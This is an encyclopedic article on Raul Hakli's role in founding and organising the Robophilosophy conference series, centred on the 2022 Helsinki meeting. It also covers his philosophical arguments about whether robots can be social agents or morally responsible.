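# Raul Hakli and the Robophilosophy Conferences, with the 2022 Helsinki Meeting

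## How Hakli helped to found the conference series

Raul Hakli is a philosopher at the University of Helsinki who works on groups, institutions and, since about 2013, robots. He is one of four founders of the Robophilosophy conferences, a biennial series on the philosophy of social robots. These robots are designed to engage with people in ways that resemble human social interaction, such as by greeting hotel guests or leading exercises in a care home. The series opened in Aarhus, Denmark, in 2014 and held its seventh meeting in August 2026. Hakli helped to organise the first meeting, and he and his Helsinki colleague Pekka Mäkelä were main organisers of the fifth, "Social Robots in Social Institutions", which took place in Helsinki from 16 to 19 August 2022.

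Hakli studied philosophy and computer science at Helsinki and received his doctorate in theoretical philosophy in 2010, according to the author's note in a later volume on robots and sociality by Hakli and Johanna Seibt. Seibt, a philosopher at Aarhus University, is the other main figure in this history. Hakli's early research concerned collective intentionality, the capacity of people to believe, want or intend something together. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs, for example, intend to move it together, in addition to each intending to walk down holding one end. The topic borders on social ontology, the branch of philosophy concerned with what social things such as money, marriages and committees are, and what keeps them in existence. With Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, Hakli studied "we-reasoning", in which a member of a group asks what we should do as well as what I should do.

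Aarhus University's programme book for the first conference, *Sociable Robots and the Future of Social Relations* (2014), lists Hakli as an associate professor at Aarhus. He had joined the university's PENSOR group (Philosophical Enquiries into Social Robotics) a year earlier to study whether the core concepts of his field apply to robots. He later returned to Helsinki, and a 2026 book edited by Seibt, Hakli and Nørskov lists him as a University Researcher in practical philosophy.

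### What "robophilosophy" means

Seibt coined the word "robophilosophy" in 2013, echoing "robo-ethics", which Giuseppe Veruggio had proposed in 2004. She wanted to signal that social robots raise problems for every part of philosophy, not only ethics. Her standing definition is "philosophy of, for, and by social robotics". *Robophilosophy*, her short glossary entry, explains what each preposition covers.

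Philosophy *of* social robotics reflects on the technology and on what it implies for older ideas. Seibt's example comes from human-robot interaction (HRI), the field that studies, mostly by experiment and observation, how people and robots deal with each other. HRI researchers have found that people accept robots as social partners and even attribute moral standing to them. A tradition that goes back to Descartes holds that self-consciousness, freedom, intentionality and moral autonomy come together, and the dominant accounts of sociality admit only beings that have all four. Seibt argues that if people sincerely socialise with machines that don't, their behaviour is evidence against the tradition. But somebody who thanks a robot may be playing along, or may be mistaken about it. The finding counts against the tradition only for someone who also accepts that everyday practice partly determines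 what "social" means, a question Hakli took up in a 2014 paper.

Philosophy *for* social robotics offers philosophical methods to people who build and test robots. Roboticists write that a machine "recognises", "greets" or "collaborates", which are words for human actions. Seibt thinks that adding "as if" does not help much if it means pretence, because treating something as a person is already the social act, so one cannot merely pretend to do it. She proposes describing the robot as simulating an action, and distinguishing degrees and types of sociality. Here she draws on Hakli's earlier argument that philosophers cannot simply relax the general requirements for sociality without disrupting many of the inferences people draw from the word.

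In philosophy *by* social robotics, researchers use robots to investigate philosophical questions and revise philosophy in light of the results. For instance, a researcher could program several robots with rival ethical theories (utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based) and observe which theory leads to decisions that fit our moral intuitions, and in which situations. The experiment would not settle the old dispute over whether a good ethical theory has to fit intuition.

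### Founder, organiser, editor, speaker

Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy Conference Series* names four founders, all philosophers: Seibt, Marco Nørskov, Hakli and Raffaele Rodogno. They started the series in 2013 within a research project funded by the Velux Foundation. Other accounts credit Seibt alone. The Goethe-Institut's *Learning How to Live With Robots*, an interview with her, introduces her as the person who launched the conference, and a blog that covers the meetings, *The Red Attraction Effect* (2026), calls her "the brains behind Robophilosophy". The two versions are compatible. Seibt supplied the name and the definition, but her glossary entry presents the idea as a summary of joint work in the PENSOR group and thanks Hakli among others. None of these accounts specifies what each founder did in 2013.

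Being a founder carried no continuing office. Seibt and Nørskov served as series organisers until 2022, which means that they looked after the series from one meeting to the next, while a larger local team ran each event. The two tiers jointly invited a programme committee of some 20 to 30 senior researchers for each meeting. Hakli was not a series organiser. His part changed from meeting to meeting:

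- In 2014 he was a main organiser with Seibt and Nørskov, sat on the programme committee, gave a talk and co-edited the proceedings. Rodogno, the fourth founder, was on the committee only.
- In 2016 Seibt and Nørskov were the main organisers. Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy 2016* (2016) lists Hakli on the programme committee and as a speaker, with Mäkelä, on "Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility".
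- In 2018 the meeting moved to Vienna, and Mark Coeckelbergh, Janina Loh and Michael Funk ran it. The University of Vienna's *Envisioning Robots in Society* (2018) has Hakli only as a speaker, again with Mäkelä, on "Bad Arguments for Responsibility Sharing". The paper fills eight pages of the proceedings, as the contents list in researchr's *robophilosophy 2018* shows, with Mäkelä as first author.
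- In 2020 he did not edit the proceedings. Whether he gave a talk or reviewed papers is unclear.
- In 2022 he was a main organiser and the first-named editor.
- In 2024 he was not among the editors, and PhilEvents' *Robophilosophy Conference 2024* places the organisers in Antwerp and Aarhus, with nobody from Helsinki.
- In 2026 his name appears neither on the Robophilosophy Conference site for Dublin nor in the call for papers that de Rijk circulated as *Robophilosophy 2026 Second CFP* (2025). He may still have attended or reviewed.

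His known work as an organiser therefore falls on two meetings, eight years apart.

### The first meeting, Aarhus 2014

The first conference ran from 20 to 23 August 2014. In the programme book's welcome, which Seibt, Hakli and Nørskov signed, they wrote that philosophers usually ask what something is, such as justice, agency or truth, by looking for the conditions that make a thing count as an instance of it. They added that social robots raise the further question of whether those conditions should apply only to humans. The organisers wondered whether philosophy would have to stop being an inquiry into the human condition and become a "general theory of interactions". They believed the conference was the first event where researchers from all the major branches of philosophy met to discuss social robots.

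They then named three issues they expected to come up throughout the talks. There were 46 talks according to the programme book, or 48 according to another version of the same text, Aarhus University's *Welcome to Robophilosophy 2014* (2014).

**Can human capacities be simulated?** The organisers asked whether some human capacities resist simulation, and whether anyone had defined "simulation" clearly enough for the answer to matter. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist at Lehigh University, observed that simulating the running of a program means running it. If sociality works the same way, a good enough simulation of it is real sociality. He thought it worth examining where "merely" simulated sociality might fall short, above all in its capacity to develop over time. Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Skövde, argued that the designers of 2014's robots treated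 the body as a sensor-and-motor interface to a computer. In his view, the robots were therefore not embodied in any sense that would support human-like cognition, and this limited how they could interact with people.

One question was whether to extend the existing vocabulary of social life to robots or create a new one. In her paper, Seibt introduced new terms for five ways in which one process can simulate another: functionally replicating, imitating, mimicking, displaying and approximating it. Hakli stayed closer to the existing vocabulary and asked what should happen to philosophers' definitions of social interaction if ordinary people apply the term to robots anyway. David Gunkel, a communication scholar at Northern Illinois University, thought the usual question of whether machines *can* have rights was the obstacle, because it leads people to look for inner properties. He preferred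 to ask whether machines *should* have rights, which treats moral status as something people negotiate in their relations with others.

**Do we want such robots?** The organisers observed that this question drew the most public attention. Kerstin Dautenhahn, a roboticist then at the University of Hertfordshire, made probably the most concrete case in favour. She presented companion robots to help elderly people live independently, and KASPAR, a robot her group had used since 2005 in play with autistic children. Illah Nourbakhsh of Carnegie Mellon University spoke on the good and bad effects of robotics on empowerment and equity. Coeckelbergh, then at De Montfort University, accepted that robots could take up many roles in social life, but expected that any attempt to automate sociality itself would fail and produce caricatures.

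The other invited speakers were the android builder Hiroshi Ishiguro, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and John Sullins, the psychologist Peter Kahn and the ethicist Wendell Wallach. Kahn reported on experiments testing, among other things, whether adults hold a humanoid robot called Robovie morally accountable for harm and whether they will keep its secret from another person. Wallach asked whether building moral machines illuminates human morality, as some pioneers of machine ethics maintained, or whether that claim was "merely hyperbole". His question bears directly on philosophy *by* robotics.

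IOS Press of Amsterdam published the proceedings, *Sociable Robots and the Future of Social Relations* (Seibt, Hakli and Nørskov, 2014), with a preface dated 15 October, less than two months after the meeting. The book contains short papers and abstracts, and its range is wide for a philosophy volume. The roboticists Rachid Alami, Aurélie Clodic and Raja Chatila used research on how humans act together to guide the design of robots that share a task with a person. The psychologist Jedediah Allen tried to explain why children copy even the useless steps when an adult shows them how to use a new object. Another contributor applied Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agents, such as companies and committees, to artificial agents. Hakli had made a similar move from groups to machines when he came to Aarhus.

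### The series since 2014

The second meeting was held jointly with TRANSOR, a research network on social robotics, and from then on the series also drew anthropologists, linguists, psychologists and roboticists. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics held its inaugural session at the 2016 meeting, and the engineers' association IEEE publicly launched its initiative on ethically aligned design at the 2018 meeting.

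| Meeting | Theme | Editors of the proceedings | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus, 20–23 August 2014 | Sociable Robots and the Future of Social Relations | Seibt, Hakli, Nørskov | 46 or 48 talks |
| Aarhus, 17–21 October 2016 | What Social Robots Can and Should Do | Seibt, Nørskov, Schack Andersen | 13 plenary talks, 10 sessions, 6 workshops |
| Vienna, 14–17 February 2018 | Envisioning Robots in Society: Power, Politics, and Public Space | Coeckelbergh, Loh, Funk, Seibt, Nørskov | close to 100 presentations, about 250 researchers |
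| Aarhus (online), 18–21 August 2020 | Culturally Sustainable Social Robotics | Nørskov, Seibt, Quick | – |
| Helsinki, 16–19 August 2022 | Social Robots in Social Institutions | Hakli, Mäkelä, Seibt | – |
| Aarhus, 20–23 August 2024 | Social Robots with AI: Prospects, Risks, and Responsible Methods | Seibt, Fazekas, Quick | over 100 talks |
| Dublin, 11–14 August 2026 | Connected Futures: Nature, Robots, and Society | proceedings due late 2026 | – |

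The organisers supplied these sizes themselves, in the *Preface* to the proceedings for Vienna and in Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy Conference 2024* for 2024. They also describe the meetings as the world's largest research events in their area. That is plausible, but the area (humanities and social science research on social robots) is narrow, and the organisers defined it themselves. Aarhus University's claim that the series had led to more than 2,000 research publications after five meetings is harder to accept. Five meetings with at most about 100 contributions each would yield at most about 500, so most of the total would have to come from journal issues and collected volumes.

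### The 2026 handbook

The founders had planned a general book on the field almost from the beginning. In 2017, Seibt's glossary entry already listed it as forthcoming from MIT Press. The book came out in January 2026 as Seibt, Hakli and Nørskov's *Robophilosophy*. The 480-page paperback has the series' definition as its subtitle and one part for each preposition in that subtitle.

The publisher calls the book a comprehensive introduction. Judging by the contributors, it is also a late product of the early meetings. Gunkel, Coeckelbergh, Nourbakhsh, Bickhard and Sullins had all spoken in Aarhus in 2014, and Nourbakhsh's chapter, "Robots, Empowerment and Equity", has the same title as his keynote that year. Benjamin Kuipers and Domenico Parisi, who write in the part on philosophy *by* robotics, gave plenary talks in 2016. Rodogno contributes a chapter on nudging by robots.

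Hakli contributed two chapters to the book. He wrote the opening chapter, "What is Robophilosophy?", with Seibt. His solo chapter, "Taking a Social Stance towards Robots", opens the part on philosophy *for* social robotics. Its title comes from an idea he and his co-authors had developed, that people can predict what a robot will do by referring to norms, roles and institutions.

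## Organising and editing the 2022 Helsinki meeting

Norms, roles and institutions were also the subject of the Helsinki meeting. The first call for papers, posted by the International Society for Presence Research (ISPR, *Call*, 2021), lists Hakli, Mäkelä and a Helsinki research group called RADAR as the main organisers. Seibt and Nørskov co-organised the meeting as organisers of the series.

### The organisers

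RADAR (Robophilosophy, AI ethics and Datafication Research) grew out of work that Hakli and Mäkelä began together after Hakli came back from Aarhus, and since 2019 it has been a group within practical philosophy at Helsinki. According to the University of Helsinki, the two lead it jointly. Its members mostly do philosophy, but they also help to develop software for robots and advise companies and public bodies on the ethics of AI. Mäkelä's own research is on trust and on collective responsibility (whether and how a group can be to blame for what it does). Both topics are prominent in the call, along with the roles and norms that social ontologists like Hakli study. The theme suited its hosts, but Hakli did not choose it alone, since he, Mäkelä and Seibt write "we chose" in the *Preface* to the proceedings.

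The local team had eight people: Hakli, Mäkelä, Dane Gogoshin, Tomi Kokkonen, Kamil Mamak, Olli Niinivaara, Pii Telakivi and Tuomas Vesterinen. All of them belonged to RADAR at some point. Mamak, a lawyer and philosopher, studies the legal status of robots. Kokkonen works on the evolution of morality, Telakivi on whether the mind extends beyond the brain, and Vesterinen on how psychiatrists classify disorders. Niinivaara studies systems such as search engines, whose results influence what people search for next. Gogoshin, a former professional composer, was writing a doctoral critique of the practice of holding people morally responsible.

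The programme committee had 13 members, compared with the usual 20 to 30. Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy Conference 2022* lists six from Helsinki and three from Aarhus. The other four were Gunkel, the roboticist Aurélie Clodic from Toulouse, Arto Laitinen of Tampere University and Dina Babushkina of the University of Twente, who had earlier been in RADAR. All four founders of the series were on the committee. If the committee chose the papers, as programme committees normally do, people from outside the two organising universities had fairly little influence on the selection.

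### The theme

The organisers started from the observation that many forms of human interaction have become institutions, which they described in the first call as "complex social forms that reproduce themselves". A university, for instance, outlives all its students and professors. In a longer second call, which survives as EasyChair's *RP2022*, they explained that people develop a practice that coordinates what they do, and then lay down rules for it. The rules state the practice's goals and values, manage its material resources and create offices with their own entitlements and responsibilities. Incentives and sanctions encourage people to comply.

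The organisers pointed out that the standard notions of sociality presuppose that everyone involved is a person. The same seems to be true of institutional roles. As part of the role, a hospital nurse has a duty to give patients the right dose, has some power to decide when to call a doctor, and can be disciplined for a mistake. If a robot takes over the medication round, the hospital has to decide whether the robot occupies part of the nurse's role or is merely equipment that a nurse uses. Patients who trusted the hospital because they trusted its nurses need another reason to trust it, and if the dose is wrong, there may be nobody who is responsible under the existing rules.

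Incentives, which the second call lists among the things to study, raise a similar difficulty. Pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal help ensure that a nurse follows the rules, but they do not influence a robot. An institution that relies on these incentives would probably have to apply them to whoever owns, maintains or supervises the robot.

The organisers named families, governments, legal systems, healthcare services, universities and business corporations as examples of institutions. They expected changes in social and health care, education, science, media and law. They included art among the suggested topics from the start and added policing in the second call. They also asked about citizens' right to an explanation, whether public institutions would need new regulation, and how large numbers of robots, with the networks and computing they depend on, would affect the environment.

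Most of these questions concern how robots affect institutions. Another is how to build robots that can recognise an institution's roles, norms and practices, as they must to work in one. This is a task for philosophy *for* social robotics, and it interested the hosts professionally. The second call also invites work on the part robots might play in "the collective construction of the social world", a topic that applies social ontology to machines.

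The definition of an institution changed slightly between the second call and the preface. In the call, institutions arise when people establish "formal and not merely informal rules", whereas in the preface the editors refer to "formal and informal rules". The later wording is better, because the call's first example is the family, and most families have few formal rules beyond those the state imposes on them. Including informal rules also makes the problem harder for robot designers, who can look up a hospital's written procedures but not its unwritten rules about when a visitor should leave the room.

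### Planning during a pandemic and a war

According to a blog post collected in *Proceedings of Robophilosophy 2022*, the organisers named Helsinki as the probable next venue at the end of the online meeting in August 2020. They were already planning the next meeting and expected that by 2022 the pandemic would be over and everyone would meet in person again.

The first call went out in November 2021. Soon afterwards another wave of COVID-19 arrived, and the organisers worried that they would not get enough submissions unless they accepted online talks. They had to replan the meeting as a hybrid event, which the series had never held before. The first three meetings were on-site and the fourth was entirely online. A second call, with later deadlines, followed at the end of 2021.

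Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, four days before the deadline for papers. Finland has a long border with Russia, and the organisers feared that some people would not feel comfortable travelling to Finland. They moved the deadline again.

| Step | First call | Second call | Conference page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop proposals due | 15 January 2022 | 15 February | 15 February |
| Abstracts of papers and posters due | 31 January | 28 February | 10 March |
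| Decisions on papers | 15 March | 15 April | 15 April |
| Full papers due before the meeting | 15 May | 15 June | 1 June |
| Final versions for the proceedings | – | – | 1 October |
| Publication of the proceedings | – | – | 15 December |

The last change to the paper deadline looks hurried. EasyChair's copy of the second call and PhilEvents' *CFP* both have 10 March at the top and 28 February further down. Authors got ten more days, but the date for decisions didn't change, which cut the time for reviewing from 46 days to 36. The editors don't explain either extension in the preface. The first fits their worry about submissions, and the second may have been related to the war, but conferences often extend their deadlines in ordinary years too.

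The list of plenary speakers also changed between the first and second calls. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, dropped out, and the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn of Göttingen joined.

### The meeting

The conference took place in Metsätalo, the university building where RADAR has its offices. The organisers announced it as an on-site event with some online talks. There were 20 thematic sessions with more than 50 research papers, as well as plenaries, workshops and posters. Fees ranged from 90 euros for students to 210 euros for people from the private sector. Aarhus University lists the Carlsberg Foundation as the main sponsor of the series. The supporters of individual conferences include four Finnish bodies: the Academy of Finland, the national federation of learned societies, and two private funders, the Kone Foundation and the Finnish Cultural Foundation.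 The Helsinki meeting was the only one held in Finland, so it was presumably the one they supported.

Six people gave plenary talks:

- Seumas Miller, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, asked whether robots can occupy institutional roles. Miller and Mäkelä had written together on collective moral responsibility in 2005.
- Sven Nyholm, a philosopher then at Utrecht, discussed whether complete control over humanlike robots is always a good thing.
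- Misselhorn examined ethical objections to autonomous weapons.
- Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University, spoke on designing and using AI responsibly.
- Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California presented robots that coach and motivate people, including stroke patients and autistic children.
- Rachid Alami of Toulouse, who had contributed to the first meeting in 2014, explained how a robot can plan and carry out a task together with a person.

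Only Miller's talk addressed the theme directly. The others related to it to varying degrees, which is normal for a conference that has to attract engineers as well as philosophers.

The workshops also mixed disciplines. Aalborg University's *Human Robot Interaction* announced one in which researchers discussed how robots and institutions shape each other. They had held its first part earlier that year at the main HRI conference. Hakli contributed to another with Clodic and two other co-authors.

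About 200 participants from 29 countries attended, and there were about 100 presentations. The Vienna meeting four years earlier had roughly as many presentations but about 50 more participants. The Helsinki figures come from the editors, who do not separate those who travelled there from those who joined online. They write that most authors were willing to attend in person, which the editors had had good reason to doubt in the winter.

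The editors, who were also organisers, call the conference "a success at all levels", citing the attendance, the quality of the talks as they saw it, and a friendly atmosphere that carried on in street cafés long into the night. They did put together a full programme under bad conditions. The attendance figures do not show whether the meeting changed how anyone designs a robot or runs a hospital. A few lines later the editors are more sober, describing the four days as a bubble and a temporary refuge from a war that was still going on as they wrote.

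### The proceedings

Hakli, Mäkelä and Seibt edited the proceedings, *Social Robots in Social Institutions* (2023), which IOS Press published as volume 366 of its series Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence and Applications. The book has 798 pages, according to a French bookseller's listing, with one section each for plenaries, session papers, workshops and posters. The session papers fall into 13 subject groups, and the publisher names elderly care, healthcare, law, education, art, ethics and religion among them.

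The first 11 session papers all deal with care or health, from the dignity of residents in German nursing homes to the accent in which a robot should give dental advice to Finland's Swedish speakers. Papers on policing, robot rights, machine ethics and classrooms follow. The emphasis on care is understandable, since developers and governments have promoted social robots most heavily in that field. The calls did not list religion among the institutions, so contributors who wrote about it evidently took the theme further than the organisers had suggested.

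The publisher's count of the book's contents is inconsistent. The blurb lists 63 papers, 41 workshop papers and 5 posters, 109 items in all, but puts the number of papers in the sessions section at 41. Adding the six plenaries makes only 47, which leaves 16 of the 63 papers unaccounted for. Somebody probably copied the number of workshop papers into the wrong place. If the sessions section has 57 papers, the plenaries bring the total to 63, and the number also agrees with the "over 50 research papers" that Aarhus University announced before the meeting. If 41 is correct, the 63 must include something else, such as workshop descriptions, and at least ten of the announced session papers are missing from the book. That would be hard to reconcile with the editors' remark that the book contains almost all the research presented.

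The word "paper" also covers different kinds of contributions. Under the rules in Aarhus University's *Submissions to Proceedings*, only people who had presented at the conference could submit. Session speakers had to write a short paper of six to ten pages, though two to four were enough for empirical work still in progress. Workshop speakers had to supply an abstract of about 500 words and could add something longer.

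Reviewing also differed between session papers and workshop contributions. Reviewers had already assessed the session papers once, so the second round was mainly editorial. For longer workshop contributions, the workshop's organiser had to find two reviewers, and the editors checked only the presentation. This may be why Finland's national research catalogue classes the workshop paper *Roboticists' Perspective on Social Robots in Social Institutions* (Clodic, Hakli and colleagues, 2022) as not peer-reviewed. Åbo Akademi University records a paper by Hägglund, Tigerstedt and colleagues (2023) from the same volume as peer-reviewed. Readers citing the book may want to check which section a paper is in.

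The rules also let authors publish a longer version elsewhere, as long as no more than 30 per cent of the text overlapped. The organisers were preparing anthologies and special issues of journals for these longer versions. Some of the publications from the series must therefore contain much the same material.

The editors aimed to publish on 15 December 2022, but the book came out about a month later. Åbo Akademi's record gives the date as 12 January 2023 and the bookseller's gives 15 January. Several catalogues date the volume 2022, including Finland's national one and the computer-science bibliography dblp, which lists the poster paper by Kühne, Jeglinski-Mende and Bendel (2022), *Tamagotchi on Our Couch*, under that year. That year may come from the planned publication date or from the conference itself. References that date the book 2022 and those that date it 2023 are to the same edition.

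### What the editors claimed in the preface

The editors write in the preface that after almost two decades of research on social robots and human-robot interaction, there is still no clear understanding of how to make sure that the technology contributes to human well-being, and no regulation to that end. They locate well-being in the practices and institutions where people experience things such as justice, privacy, friendship and beauty, and they acknowledge that these values may vary between cultures. The meeting's theme matters because, if people depend on institutions for what they value most, a robot that weakens an institution can do harm even when it treats each individual well.

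The editors recommend that researchers in the humanities and social sciences work with roboticists, and claim that "only if" the two sides join forces can we create futures worth living. They don't argue for this claim, and it is too strong, since engineers have sometimes built useful and harmless machines without consulting a philosopher. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that engineers who don't understand what a role or a norm is will find it hard to foresee how their robots will affect a school or a court. The editors also want "socio-cultural values" to guide social robotics rather than "mere economic utilities", but they don't discuss what a care home should do when it can afford a robot but not an extra nurse.

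The editors assert that robots are already changing institutions to some extent, but give no example. Most of the questions from the calls reappear in the preface as open questions: how robots affect trust and responsibility, how institutions can prevent harm, what the environmental costs are, and how to give a robot some grasp of social norms. The editors write that the conference "advanced the discussion" of these questions, but they do not summarise the answers or mention that the contributors disagreed. Another open question is how to understand sociality when one party is a robot, a problem Hakli had been working on since the first meeting in 2014.

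## What Hakli argued in his own conference papers

Hakli's paper for the first meeting, *Social Robots and Social Interaction* (2014), starts from a mismatch between how people talk about robots and how philosophers define social interaction. People say they talked or played a game with a robot, and some evidently regard this as social interaction, but they do not credit the robot with every capacity that philosophers consider necessary for it. In two later papers, one with Mäkelä and one with the philosopher Víctor Fernández Castro and the roboticist Aurélie Clodic, Hakli asked whether a robot can be responsible for what it does, and what would make it social in a less demanding sense.

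### Conversations and commitments

Hakli introduced the 2014 programme book with Seibt and Nørskov, and in his own abstract for it he takes Margaret Gilbert's theory as his example of a demanding account. Gilbert, a leading figure in social ontology, argues that people who do something together are jointly committed to it. If two friends go for a walk together, each has to keep to a pace the other can manage, and if one turns off without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Neither can cancel the commitment alone. Strangers who happen to walk side by side have no such obligations. On Gilbert's account a conversation also involves a joint commitment, so someone who wanders off in the middle of one has failed in an obligation. Hardly anyone would think the same of a robot whose battery ran out in mid-sentence.

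Three claims therefore cannot all be true: people have conversations with robots, conversations require commitments that bring obligations, and robots have no obligations.

Hakli first approached the conflict by asking what it is for a robot to have a capacity. For a realist, that depends on what is going on in the robot. If it cannot have obligations, it cannot have conversations either, and people who think otherwise are mistaken or speaking loosely. For an ascriptivist, having a capacity is largely a matter of what others can properly ascribe. This does not remove the conflict by itself, because Hakli starts from the claim that people do not ascribe all the required capacities to robots. If nobody thinks that the robot owes them anything, the ascriptivist has little more reason than the realist to say that it does.

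He also asked what philosophers are trying to do when they analyse a concept. If they want to describe how people use the words "social interaction", the fact that people sincerely speak of conversations with robots is evidence against Gilbert's analysis. If they want to understand what holds human social life together, Gilbert can reply that she was not describing how people talk about machines. Philosophers may also propose a new definition because it would be more useful.

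Hakli thought the requirements might need to be reconsidered. However, dropping the one about commitments would mean we could infer less from the fact that people were having a conversation. At present, if Anna and Ben were having a conversation and Ben left halfway through, we can infer that he owed her an explanation. Without that requirement, we couldn't infer this even about Anna and Ben unless we added that both of them are human.

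One can also reject the claim that robots have no obligations. Hakli limited that claim to the current stage of social robotics. In the same proceedings, John Michael and Alessandro Salice's *(How) Can robots make commitments?* (2014) discussed designing robots that make commitments, are motivated to honour them and expect the same of others. In *Robot rights in joint action*, Löhr (2022) used imagined cases to argue that even a robot without feelings can have entitlements against the people it works with. Such cases need careful handling. If a person and a robot are carrying a table and the person suddenly lets go, the person does seem to have done something wrong, but perhaps only to whoever owns the table or the robot.

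### The argument from a robot's history

If you have an obligation, others can normally hold you responsible for not meeting it. Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually name a capacity that robots lack. Robert Sparrow named the capacity to suffer, since it is hard to see how one could punish something that cannot suffer. Rodogno, another founder of the series, named moral feelings together with an understanding of when they are appropriate. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, their paper for the 2016 meeting, Hakli and Mäkelä thought this strategy was good in general but had a weakness, because roboticists can always reply that they will build the missing capacity into the next generation of robots.

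They looked for an argument that would survive this reply, and began by comparing robots with groups. People make both, and both can reason, sometimes better than any individual person. Animals, the more common comparison, lack the kind of rationality that responsibility seems to require. Mäkelä had argued in 2007 that it is unfair to hold a group itself responsible, over and above its members. A company can have a policy that none of its directors personally favours, so in a sense it has a mind of its own. But its members gave it its purpose and decision-making procedure, and it can act only when they act. They stay in control of what they do for it, so the responsibility is ultimately theirs.

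Engineers give a robot its capacities, just as members give a group its purpose. But a running robot can act without anyone controlling it, which a group never can. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore could not base their argument on continuing human control, and needed to show that a robot's origin is enough to undermine its responsibility.

The word "autonomous" can cause confusion here because engineers and moral philosophers use it differently. Engineers call a robot autonomous if it perceives its surroundings, learns and acts without an outside operator. Moral philosophers mean something closer to self-government, the ability to examine one's desires and values and endorse or change them. A delivery robot that finds its own way through a hospital is autonomous in the engineers' sense but might not be in the philosophers'.

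Hakli and Mäkelä relied on an example from the American philosopher Alfred Mele to link autonomy to the origin of an agent's values. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann but cannot persuade her. He hires psychologists to find out which values make Ann so productive, and brainwashers to instil them in Beth and erase any that compete. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Because their minds are now alike in every relevant respect, the difference must lie in how each acquired her values.

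With this example in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that engineers have built a robot with every mental capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its own values.
2. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least in some measure.
3. Whether an agent is autonomous depends on how it acquired its values, as well as on what its mind is like now.
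4. An agent does not authentically have a value if the value is compelled.
5. A robot needs at least one built-in goal, or it would do nothing at all, and it cannot get rid of that goal.
6. The robot did not arrange this itself, so the goal is compelled.
7. The robot's responsibility for whatever it does because of that goal is therefore undermined.

Steps 4 to 6 depend on Mele's technical terms. A *pro-attitude* is any attitude in favour of something, such as a desire, a value or a preference. It is practically *unsheddable* if the agent's psychology prevents her from getting rid of it or greatly weakening it, and also from deliberately bringing about conditions in which she could. A pro-attitude is *compelled*, as the term is used here, if it is unsheddable and the agent did not arrange for it to be so. If a smoker asks a hypnotist to give her a permanent aversion to cigarettes, for example,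 the resulting attitude is not compelled, because she arranged for it to be unsheddable.

Beth differs from a new robot in one respect, because she had values of her own before she was brainwashed. Mele had anticipated the case of an agent with no earlier values. He imagined a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values already in place, and concluded that these values are compelled too, even though the devil overrode nothing.

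Step 5 is meant to cover robots that learn. In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores what happens, and the robot gradually changes its behaviour to raise its total score. Suppose a hospital robot gains a point for each delivery and loses ten for each collision. It may discover routes that its programmer never thought of. But on Hakli and Mäkelä's account, it does not learn to stop pursuing deliveries and avoiding collisions, because those scores direct all its learning.

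Hakli and Mäkelä expected critics to object that people did not choose their genes or upbringing either. They replied that being shaped from outside does not in itself destroy autonomy, because it matters how one is shaped. In their example, a tyrannical father, a soldier, raises his son to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, and after a long crisis becomes a peace activist. His upbringing gave him his values but left him able to abandon them. Hakli and Mäkelä doubted that we can even imagine a similar story about a robot that got bored with factory work and took up mathematics.

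The reply works for values like the soldier's, but it is less convincing for basic drives. Most people cannot shed their aversion to pain or their attachment to their children, and they did not arrange to have either. Hakli and Mäkelä also accept Mele's view that the source of a compulsion need not be an agent, so they cannot say that evolution is harmless merely because nobody planned it. Many human drives therefore appear to be compelled by their own definition. They might answer that people have plenty of other values that they *can* shed, and that step 2 asks for autonomy only "in some measure". But the robot in step 1 can also reflect on its values and adopt the ones that reason supports best. To distinguish the robot from humans, they would have to show that everything it values still depends on its built-in goal, and that human values do not depend on human drives in the same way.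 They assert the first claim and do not argue for the second.

Treating the reward function as something the robot wants raises a further difficulty. Hakli and Mäkelä say that if we ascribe beliefs and desires to the robot at all, we should understand the reward function as a pro-attitude. But engineers use the reward function to train the robot and can often switch it off afterwards, leaving the robot to act on what it has learned. The robot may then pursue something other than what the programmer rewarded. It would still not have chosen its goals, but whether it could abandon them would depend on its design.

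Hakli and Mäkelä were fairly cautious. They called their aim diagnostic, meaning that they wanted to find support for the common intuition that robots are not responsible in the way people are. Parts of the paper are bolder, especially the statement that robots "cannot be morally responsible" because other agents designed and programmed them. The argument supports a weaker conclusion, that a robot with a full set of mental capacities may still not be responsible, and that its designers cannot settle the question by adding another capacity.

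Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues against the bolder claim. Philosophers test theories of free will with "design cases", imagined people who seem not to be responsible because somebody designed them, and Gudmunsen compares robots with these people. Defenders of the theories have replied to the cases in different ways. According to Gudmunsen, each reply allows a designed agent to be responsible, although some restrict the design much more than others. If this is right, being designed does not rule out responsibility, and Hakli and Mäkelä would have to say which designs do. They could reasonably start with their remarks on unsheddable goals.

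Gogoshin, a colleague in Hakli and Mäkelä's research group, objects to their whole approach in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*. The paper starts from what people actually do when they hold each other responsible, much of which serves to regulate behaviour. On this account, a robot that reliably follows moral rules could belong to the moral community, whatever its history. But this changes what "responsible" means, because Hakli and Mäkelä were asking whether a robot could deserve blame, and a robot could respond well to correction without deserving any.

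Hakli and Mäkelä later extended the argument in a journal article, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They also argued there against the idea that people and robots could together form a group agent that is responsible for what it does.

### Predicting a robot by the norms it follows

In *What does it take to be a social agent?*, Fernández Castro, Hakli and Clodic (2020) defend calling robots social, even if robots are not responsible and cannot commit themselves to anything. They do so by asking what an observer has to assume to make sense of a robot's behaviour.

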